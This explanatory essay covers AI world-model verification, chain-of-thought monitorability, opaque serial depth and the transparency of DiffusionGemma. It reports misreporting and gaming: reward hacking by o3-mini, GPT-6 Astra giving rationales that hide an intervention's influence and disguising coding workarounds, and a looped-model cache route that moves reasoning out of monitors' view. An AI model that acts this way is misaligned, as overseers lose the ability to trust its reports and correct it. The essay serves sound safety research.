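Two research agendas linked to the paper would give people different roles. One is the Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple, a co-author, developed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its plan was for experts, with help from AI, to write explicit world models and specifications in a formal language. People would scrutinise the model before anyone used it. An AI system would then have to supply proofs that its actions were safe, and separate software would check the proofs.

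Yoshua Bengio's proposal, which he later named Scientist AI, is a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier version of the idea. Instead of one world model, a neural network learns to sample from many possible theories T, according to how probable each is given the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

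Keeping more than one theory has a clear advantage when data are missing. Suppose there are two theories of the door lock, one with an alarm and one without, that are equally probable at first. If the records never contain three wrong codes in a row, both theories explain them equally well, so each stays at 50%. A program-writing system that keeps only one program might discard the one with the alarm, but a system that keeps both theories would still warn that a third wrong code may set off a siren. It can give this warning only if one of its theories includes the alarm.

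It is less clear how people would audit so many theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. As with natural language autoencoders, the text can allow the theory to be recovered and still mislead its reader. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

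### Can people check a model of the real world?

A model of the bank is easy to read if it leaves out employees, customers and thieves, but then it can't support a guarantee about strangers. A model that describes these people accurately may be too large for anyone to write or check. Results from Atari make this objection look serious, since over 4,000 lines of code for one 1980s game predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think writing a single program is intractable "not just for the real world, but even for Atari".

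Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They also concede that models of people may have to trade interpretability against accuracy. But they point out that a world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and that different parts can meet different standards, with strict models of the hardware and looser ones of society.

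The game experiments partly support them. PoE-World reached the key with a model that was wrong about most frames, so a model can be inaccurate overall and still be good enough for its purpose. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed a set of constraints that ruled out physically impossible scenes, accuracy hardly changed, from 31% to 30%, but the agent reached the key in only two of nine attempts instead of five. Aguilar Martín's program, however, was right almost everywhere but wrong about the one rule that mattered. An auditor who reads only the parts relevant to the specification has to know in advance which parts those are.

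Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger to humanity, and that if such plans are possible, it must also be possible to model the world accurately enough. This is a good reply to the claim that no accurate model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could check one. MuZero, for example, uses a model that nobody can read, and plans well enough with it to beat the best human Go players.

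Their more useful reply, about uncertainty, is that the model should include an estimate of how often it may be wrong, which the verifier can take into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system will meet the specification in the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof over 1,000 steps guarantees a probability of only 37%. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. By a standard bound that Aguilar Martín applies to his tests, establishing such a rate with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 random tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the system will face.

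Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. They suggest keeping models of people readable by listing what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. At the bank, the model could include the rule that a stranger may enter any code. That rule is short and certainly true, but the verifier can't prove that no stranger gets in, because a stranger might enter the right code.

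The modeller could assume instead that the stranger guesses at random. With a four-digit code and three different guesses before the alarm, the chance of getting in is 3 in 10,000. This might be an acceptable risk, but the calculation is wrong if the stranger has watched an employee enter the code. An auditor could find the assumption in one line of the program and reject it. If a black-box simulator had learned the same assumption, the auditor would have to run experiments to discover it.

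## Chain of thought, and when text counts as a readable state

A language model can write a world model as a program that people can read afterwards. Many language models also write while they work. Before answering, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, ordinary text in which it tries out steps, checks them and sometimes changes course. Developers have other language models read this text to look for misbehaviour. A model is monitorable to the extent that a person or machine reading this text can tell what the model is doing.

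In a chain of thought, the text so far is the state, and the network that picks the next token is the transition rule. People can read the text, but not the computation that picks each token. Similarly, a lock could have a display that reads "two wrong tries" and a trained network that computes the next display.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A transformer produces one token at a time. For each token, it passes a vector of activations up through a fixed stack of layers and picks the next token at the top. Attention lets each layer use what the layer below it produced for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack or across to later tokens, but not down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom one only if the model picks a token and takes it back in as input.

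Suppose a network has four layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one. The network can do only four steps without writing anything down, however long the prompt is. To do twelve, it has to write down an intermediate result after the fourth step and again after the eighth.

A token also carries little information. Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The vector its top layer produces has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much, but only the token is passed back to the bottom layer.

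Apart from chance in the choice of each token, the text so far and the fixed weights determine everything the model does next. The text is therefore the complete state, and it consists of words. The software caches some activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text, so they add nothing to the state. What the words mean to a reader may still differ from how the model uses them.

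### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than the simpler count of layers, because it isn't always clear what a layer is. They break a computation into gates, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a simple function to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so the depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel processing.

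Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Gates on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two helpers can each add a pair at the same time and one of them can then add the two sums. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network does 47 operations.

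If people can read only the input and the output, all nine steps are opaque. If they could also read the four outputs of the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would run from the input to that layer, and the opaque serial depth would fall to 6. In general, if f_u is the function that computes a readable node u from the readable nodes before it, then

opaque serial depth = the largest Depth(f_u) over all readable nodes u

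Depth here means the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuit, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could compute almost anything in few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so they construct one circuit that works and count its depth, which gives an upper bound. For the Gemma 3 models, with tokens as the only readable nodes, the bounds are:

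| Model | Layers | Bound for a context of T tokens | At the maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, looking up the input token takes 19 steps. Each of the 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens takes 169 steps, and each of the four that attend to the whole context takes 181. The final steps take 29. Doubling the context adds only eight steps to the total.

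Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software that calculates a bound in seconds, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their own. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B (11,268) with a mixture-of-experts model (4,096), which uses only some of its weights for each token. But the second model has 28 layers where Gemma has 48, and they calculated its depth for 512 tokens instead of 128,000, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the experts.

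### Serial work that only looks serial

The definition uses the shallowest circuit because some calculations only seem to need many steps in a row. Take the door lock after 1,024 entries. Each entry multiplies the state by a five-by-five matrix, which takes a depth of 4, so following the entries one at a time takes a depth of 4,096. But the matrices can be multiplied together in pairs first. Ten rounds of this reduce 1,024 matrices to one, which takes a depth of 40, and applying that matrix to the starting state takes 4 more. (This ignores the step of looking up the matrix for each entry.)

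So a model with modest depth could work out whether the alarm is sounding after a thousand entries without writing anything down. A model with low opaque serial depth has to write things down only for problems that have no such shortcut. Complexity theorists believe many problems don't have one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance.

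Safety researchers care about opaque serial depth because a system with low depth has to do some of any long planning in text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the worst things an AI system might do, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of itself, seem to require many dependent steps of planning.

### How other architectures change the depth

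Some designs let information travel further than others without becoming text. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of each vector, and C the number of reasoning steps. O(…) means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Architecture | What travels without becoming text | Opaque serial depth | If the reasoning is twice as long |
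|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Activations, up the stack and across to later tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) | Slightly higher |
| Recurrent network | A state vector, from each token to the next | O((L + T) log D) | Up to about twice as high |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The top layer's vector, back to the bottom layer | O(LC(log T + log D)) | Slightly more than twice as high |
| Black-box memory | Stored activations that later runs can read and change | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Depends on all the earlier runs too |

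COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard example of continuous latent reasoning. The model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of picking a token. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B reasons for 1,000 steps, the longest unreadable stretch is at most 4,490 serial operations when it reasons in text, and at most about 4.5 million when it reasons in vectors. The total amount of serial computation is roughly the same in both cases, but a reader can inspect the text version at 1,000 points.

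The figure for recurrent networks applies only when the updates have to run one at a time. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, point out that two recurrent designs in recent language models, Mamba and DeltaNet, don't have this restriction. Their updates can be combined much as the lock's matrices can, so they increase the depth only moderately.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it picks a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one that can repeat a block of layers any number of times, and they argue that it can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Repeating the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k. The change may be modest, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 run once, but a developer can easily increase k later.

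Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and the depths of these models have grown slowly in recent years. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Sheffield's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values. The 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a depth of at most 1,922 by Sheffield's count and 4,442 by Brown-Cohen's. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a published model's, measuring both the same way.

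### Deciding what a person can read

All of these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that "readable" has no precise definition, and suggest two ways to judge it.

One way to test whether a node is readable is to see whether people can answer questions about the computation from the node alone. Researchers set up a situation where they know some fact, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer, and check whether a reader can recover it. Even a perfectly readable node may not contain every answer, so readers may not get a perfect score. Researchers can also search for questions that the reader can't answer even though the node must contain the information. In practice, the reader is usually another language model, because people are slow.

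The other is to look at how training shaped the node. People can probably read it if training pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and no other pressure was very strong, because a model predicts human writing best when it uses words as people do. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems adds another pressure, since it rewards any text that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still much weaker than the first, but warn that more of it could make the text less readable.

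Sheffield and colleagues propose a more specific version of the training criterion. It is fairly permissive, because no amount of ordinary reinforcement learning disqualifies a node. They call a node "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining gave the node its outputs by having the model imitate material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as text.
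- The node still produces only those outputs, apart from a few special tokens with known meanings.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the tokens, because this would tune the tokens for the model's next step regardless of what they mean to people.

The third condition closes a loophole involving natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back. A developer could put one between every two consecutive steps of a latent-reasoning model and claim that the model's reasoning is in English. But if the text has to preserve the activations almost perfectly, it may become an arbitrary code in which, for example, "the door is on fire" means that two attempts were wrong.

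### Five kinds of reasoning state

Suppose a model is tracking the door lock and has to pass on the fact that there have been two wrong tries. The table applies each test to five ways of passing this on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss added abstract tokens, so the verdict on those extends their reasoning.

| What the model passes on | Example | Can readers answer questions from it? | Did training tie it to human text? | Natural-language-rooted? |
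|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning text | "two wrong tries" | Mostly | Yes, unless other training is very strong | Yes |
| Text that later training has garbled | "tries vantage two overs" | Less and less | At first, but the tie has weakened | Yes |
| A mixture of tokens | 70% "two" and 30% "three" | Needs testing | Yes | No |
| COCONUT vectors | (1, −1, 3, 1, −1) | Needs testing | No, if training shaped them only to solve problems | No |
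| Added abstract tokens | K3 | Needs testing | No | No |

COCONUT's vectors, like the codes of the scrambled lock, might still be readable if somebody finds the right decoder. One candidate is the logit lens, which shows the tokens a model would predict from a given vector. If the vectors were the ones that pretraining assigned to ordinary tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count them as readable.

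Abstract tokens are like the labels K1 to K5. In 2026, Ramji and colleagues trained a language model to reason with new tokens that had no particular relationship to human language. These should be easier to study than vectors because a reader can list every place where K3 appears and look for a pattern. Sheffield and colleagues consider a simpler rule, which would count any point as readable if only a few bits pass through it. Under that rule, abstract tokens count as readable and COCONUT's vectors don't. The rule would be easier to state exactly, but a few bits help a reader little if nobody knows what they mean.

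The two papers disagree about whether mixtures of tokens are readable. Some methods feed the model a weighted average of the vectors for likely tokens instead of choosing one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this average as readable because the training hasn't changed and experiments suggest that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because pretraining didn't include such averages. For 1,000 steps, the opaque serial depth differs by a factor of about 1,000 depending on which view is used.

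The main advantage of Redwood's rule is that a company can apply it before training, when it can still choose a different design. At that point, there is no reasoning text to ask questions about. The disadvantage is that garbled text counts as readable however bad it gets. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately because they think legibility is harder to define, and they worry that requiring it would lead companies to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

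This is a reasonable choice for a design rule, but "interpretable bottleneck" is a misleading name for it, because a garbled sentence is hard to follow even if the model once wrote good English. The rule is better understood as a limit on how much a model can do between tokens. Finding out whether anyone can understand those tokens requires testing the finished model.

Readable text may not explain how the model got from one sentence to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their argument about training covers only the information in a state, not the algorithm that produced it. A chain of thought often explains the algorithm too, because models have learned from people who wrote out their reasoning. But a model that writes "two wrong tries" and then "so the next one sets off the alarm" may have computed the second line in a way that neither line describes.

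### How informative the text has been

The case for reading the chain of thought rests largely on comparisons with monitors without access to it. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues made this comparison in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, and used one language model to monitor another, OpenAI's o3-mini, on coding tasks. Monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini effectively though it was the weaker model.

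Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, then developed three kinds of test, which OpenAI now uses on its models:

| Kind of test | What researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Give a problem with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
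| Outcome property | Choose a task in which some property of the output is easy to check | Whether the output has that property, such as code that cheats |

Their g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since released most of the test data and the scoring code. In these tests, longer chains of thought generally make a model easier to monitor.

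A monitor can do well on such tests and still miss an influence that nobody thought to ask about, as with the probes for Othello-GPT. Stress tests and paraphrasing are more direct ways to look for hidden content. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models struggled to evade a monitor when instructed to, on problems they could solve only by writing out their reasoning.

In a paraphrase test, researchers reword a model's reasoning and check whether it still performs as well. Performance should drop if the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, because rewording should destroy it. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately harm a model that hasn't been trained for it, for example by removing words that express doubt. They also describe an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model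 performed similarly whether it was trained on original reasoning or on paraphrases. This suggests that most of the useful content was in the ordinary meaning, but a model could still use hidden signals on rare occasions without affecting its average score.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. According to OpenAI, Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The comparisons that follow are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and cover tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything.

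Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In three test environments, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. In these cases, the text seems to have become less informative but not less truthful.

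Two environments, one using health questions and the other testing for destructive actions, are more worrying because the difference remained even at greater lengths. In both, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that made the answer look independent of it. This failure of faithfulness is hard to detect by reading, because the explanation is clear and sensible even though it leaves out one of the causes. On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the intervention more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

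In coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra also tended to present its workaround as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, and it found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

That last finding is reassuring only for tasks that need written reasoning, and Astra needed it less than earlier models did. With its reasoning switched off, it could do far more than they could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute results suggesting that the length of task a model can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

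Access is another limit, because a state can be in plain English and still be closed to most of the people who might want to scrutinise it. When Apollo Research, an outside organisation, evaluated Astra, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

### What the statement about depth leaves open

Press reports at the time of the release suggested that Astra was a looped transformer. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

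OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September (TNW, 2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If this refers to the whole computation between readable tokens, it rules out anything like a scaled-up COCONUT. But Sheffield and colleagues say even a doubling in depth would equal years of growth in ordinary transformers. They consider it plausible that OpenAI's previous models were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

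It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for each token or for a whole run. The two are the same in an ordinary transformer, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) shows how they can differ in a looped one. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by reusing places in the cache. Suppose the model runs its loop ten times for each token but the cache has room for only five of the results. The sixth pass then overwrites the result of the first, so the first pass for the next token can read what the sixth pass produced for the previous one. This moves information from a late pass to an early one without turning it into text. After 1,000 tokens, an unreadable path could run through roughly 5,000 passes, even though no token gets more than ten.

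OpenAI hasn't published how Astra's cache works, and MBaert has no direct evidence that it works like this. One commenter on the post said that if it did, OpenAI's statements would be close to lies.

MBaert also tested several OpenAI models on long chains of arithmetic with no reasoning text. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best model, and seven times as long as those of GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical tricks that let Astra predict the result without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions of the test that made such tricks harder, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

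This is an informal experiment, but it suggests that depth is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model will do without text. Depth only sets a limit, and better training may let a model use more of the depth it already has. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka makes the related point in Astra's defence that repeating layers doesn't in itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model may also need fewer written steps.

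OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that its architecture isn't what made Astra better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. That claim doesn't cover the overall decrease in monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues think public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important cause of that decrease. OpenAI could narrow the dispute without revealing its design by reporting the depth of a whole run as a multiple of a published model's depth.

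## DiffusionGemma, with states and process tested separately

A model that writes a chain of thought adds one token at a time and can't change earlier ones, so the text is in the order the model produced it. DiffusionGemma, an experimental open-weight model from Google DeepMind, drafts 256 tokens at once and then revises the whole block several times. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it in *DiffusionGemma* on 10 June as a way to generate text up to four times faster. The model passes vectors as well as tokens from one draft to the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether people can read what passes between drafts and, separately, whether the drafts show how the model reached its answer.

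### From random tokens to text

The block of 256 tokens is called the canvas. As the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains, the software first fills the canvas with random tokens and then improves it in a series of denoising steps:

1. The network reads the prompt, the canvas and the vectors from the previous step. Attention runs in both directions, so each position can draw on all the others.
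2. For each position, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 262,000.
3. The software picks a token for each position at random, according to these probabilities.
4. It keeps the tokens at the positions where the network was most certain, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

The software measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a single token has all the probability. It accepts tokens in order, starting with the most certain, and stops once the entropies of the accepted tokens total more than 0.1. If the four lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.5, it accepts three tokens, because the total is 0.05 before the third and 0.11 before the fourth. It chooses again at every step, so a token accepted at one step can be dropped at the next.

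The process ends after 48 steps, or earlier if the network's predictions are nearly certain at every position and its most likely tokens haven't changed since the previous step. It takes about 12 steps on average. The finished canvas then becomes part of the prompt, and the model starts on the next canvas.

The vectors that travel beside the tokens form the self-conditioning matrix:

S(t) = softmax(ℓ(t) / τ(t)) · W

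Here ℓ(t) holds the network's raw scores at step t, with a row for each position and a column for each token. The temperature τ(t) falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 steps, which makes the probabilities sharper. W is the embedding matrix, which contains the vector for each token, so each row of S(t) is a weighted average of token vectors. If the network gives "two" a probability of 70% and "three" 30%, the row is 0.7 times the vector for "two" plus 0.3 times the vector for "three". At the next step, the model passes this row through a small network and adds the result to the vector of the token now on the canvas. Where the software has inserted a random token, the row is the only record of what the model had guessed.

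Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary language model. The new model is much faster but less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 73.2%, compared with 82.3% for Gemma 4.

### Variable and algorithmic transparency

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. Variable transparency is whether we understand snapshots of the model's state partway through its computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether we can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

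Variable transparency is close to the readability of states. Between two denoising steps, the state consists of the prompt, the canvas, the matrix S(t) and some bookkeeping values, such as the step number that sets the temperature.

Algorithmic transparency concerns how one output came about, so it matches readable transition rules only loosely. Nobody can read Gemma 4's transition function, which, like DiffusionGemma's, is in the weights of a transformer, but people can often follow Gemma 4's reasoning from the text. Conversely, the caretaker of the door lock may know all fifteen rules and still not know how last night's alarm came about, because nobody kept a log. Algorithmic transparency resembles Creel's run transparency in that both concern a particular run. It also depends on variable transparency, since by definition the reader works from the snapshots.

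### Depth with and without readable vectors

If the vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma can do a lot of work between readable points. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest computation between such points, for sequences of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 21,235 |
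| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 |

The bound is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable, because the longest unreadable stretch then covers a single denoising step.

The larger figure assumes all 48 steps and exceeds the smaller one by 584,445, or exactly 12,435 for each of the 47 extra steps. At that rate, a typical canvas of 12 to 16 steps would have a bound of about 160,000 to 210,000. That is still seven to ten times the figure for Gemma 4, so it matters a lot whether people can read the vectors.

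In the table, Gemma 4 26B has a much higher bound than the 31B model, even though it is smaller. The 31B model uses all its weights for every token, while the 26B model has mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of their many small networks, called experts. To do this efficiently, the code sorts the tokens by expert and later restores their original order. Engels and colleagues explain that the sorting doesn't affect the result, so it adds nothing to the true depth, but the software that calculates the bounds can't detect this and counts the sorting anyway.

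The 26B model's higher bound is therefore no evidence that it can do more serial reasoning. An upper bound rules out greater depth, but comparing two upper bounds is informative only if they exceed the true depths by similar amounts. Sorting takes fewer steps for short sequences, so it would have raised the bound less in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 512-token test of a mixture-of-experts model.

The comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B is safer because the two share an architecture, but it isn't exact. For example, if sorting adds 8,000 to both figures, the corrected ratio is about 1.2 instead of 1.1.

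### Removing everything but the likeliest tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues disagree with Sheffield and colleagues about mixtures of tokens, which Engels and colleagues tested by experiment. Before each step, Engels and colleagues changed the probabilities behind S(t). They left the probabilities of the most likely tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. One version kept the eight most likely tokens at each position. Another kept every token with a probability of at least 0.03, which is at most 33 tokens.

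DiffusionGemma did as well as the unmodified model on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks when either restriction was applied at every step and position. Stricter limits tended to lower its scores. This suggests that, on average, these tasks don't require whatever else the vectors contain. The model could still use it on particular problems, and Engels and colleagues leave finding such problems to future work.

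The restricted vectors also retain exact probabilities, and those eight numbers could carry information that the eight words don't. A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, kept only the most likely token at each position. With the normal settings, the model often got stuck repeating one token. When the researchers doubled the maximum number of steps to 96 and made the software slower to commit to tokens, the repetition mostly stopped and the model performed well. They conclude that the drop in performance under strict limits came largely from the sampling settings. This is good evidence that ordinary reasoning tasks need little more than words, although the extra steps also gave the model more chances to work out an answer.

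### What the tokens were

A vector made of a few tokens is readable only if those tokens mean something to a reader. To check this, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They turned off early stopping, so that every canvas took 48 steps, and sorted the likeliest tokens at each position into the first of these categories that fitted:

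- the final token at the same position
- a final token up to ten positions away
- a token similar in meaning to the final one at the same position
- a token similar in meaning to a final one nearby
- other, which they counted as uninterpretable

"Similar" meant that a token was one of the 50 closest to the final one in the embedding matrix of Gemma 4 31B.

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens fitted one of the first four categories even in the earliest steps, so less than 15% were uninterpretable. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the researchers put the uninterpretable share in the early steps at about 10%. The vectors mostly held guesses about the text the model was about to write.

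The top eight tokens were much harder to interpret, especially in late steps, when the network is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think those seven may be noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. Both restrictions preserved performance, but only the 0.03 threshold left mostly readable tokens.

The categories measure resemblance to the final text, which isn't quite the same as readability. A common word such as "the" can match a nearby position by chance, and a token can be readable and important to the answer without resembling anything in the final text.

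### Watching an answer change

The case studies show what the model does between the first draft and the last. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. An ordinary model would have to commit to a number before writing any reasoning. DiffusionGemma's leading guesses changed as it went:

| Step | Answer on the canvas |
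|---|---|
| 3 | A two-digit number, most likely 12, and a one-digit number, about equally likely |
| 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence |

Between steps 4 and 7, the model filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and then changed the answer above it. Engels and colleagues call 9 incorrect, but it would be right if 400 itself counted. The technical report has a similar example, a sum whose answer is −25. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 within five steps.

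Non-chronological reasoning also appears in other forms. When asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model predicted with near certainty after one step that nothing would come after position 55, before the answer's words were settled. The final answer had 50 tokens. In code, the model often settled the main loop before the variables and comments that come earlier in the function. Self-correction sometimes fails because the model commits to a wrong answer so early that later reasoning doesn't change it.

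Engels and colleagues use "smearing" for drafts that don't form one coherent text. In token smearing, a word such as "bracket" is set to appear but its exact position isn't settled, so the model gives it some probability at several neighbouring positions. In sequence smearing, two whole sequences overlap. At step 3 in the table, every word after the answer had two possible positions, one for a single-digit answer and one for a longer answer. Engels and colleagues observed sequence smearing only as a way of handling spacing, and found no convincing case in which the model held two texts with quite different meanings.

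The follow-up study may have found one. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma first wrote "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome, and later switched to a correct answer, "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability while the first was still on the canvas. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing that probability partway through.

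In another test, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. The researchers raised the probability of H in the vector for the first letter but kept G the most likely. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K. Someone who read only the most likely tokens would have seen the answer change for no visible reason. The model didn't use unlikely candidates in parallel this way when multiplying, and the researchers found no sign of complicated reasoning that a reader of the probabilities couldn't follow.

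The clearest case of a missing step is what Engels and colleagues call intermediate-context reasoning. They asked the model for a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, but with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore omits a digit that the model needed to get the right answer.

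### Why the process is harder to follow

Each token in Gemma 4's output can depend only on earlier ones, so there are 32,640 possible links among 256 tokens. In DiffusionGemma, any position in one draft can affect any position in the next, which makes 65,536 possible links per step and nearly 800,000 over twelve steps. A reader may understand every word in every draft and still be unable to tell which words in one draft led to which words in the next.

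There are also fewer drafts to compare. Gemma 4 produces 256 tokens in 256 readable steps, while DiffusionGemma typically takes about 12, so much more changes from one snapshot to the next. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order in which tokens settled across 686 prompts. They found a partial tendency for tokens to settle from left to right, but about 13 to 26 typically settled in the same step. For some kinds of prompt, up to 72% of all token pairs settled together, and the snapshots can't show which token in such a pair settled first.

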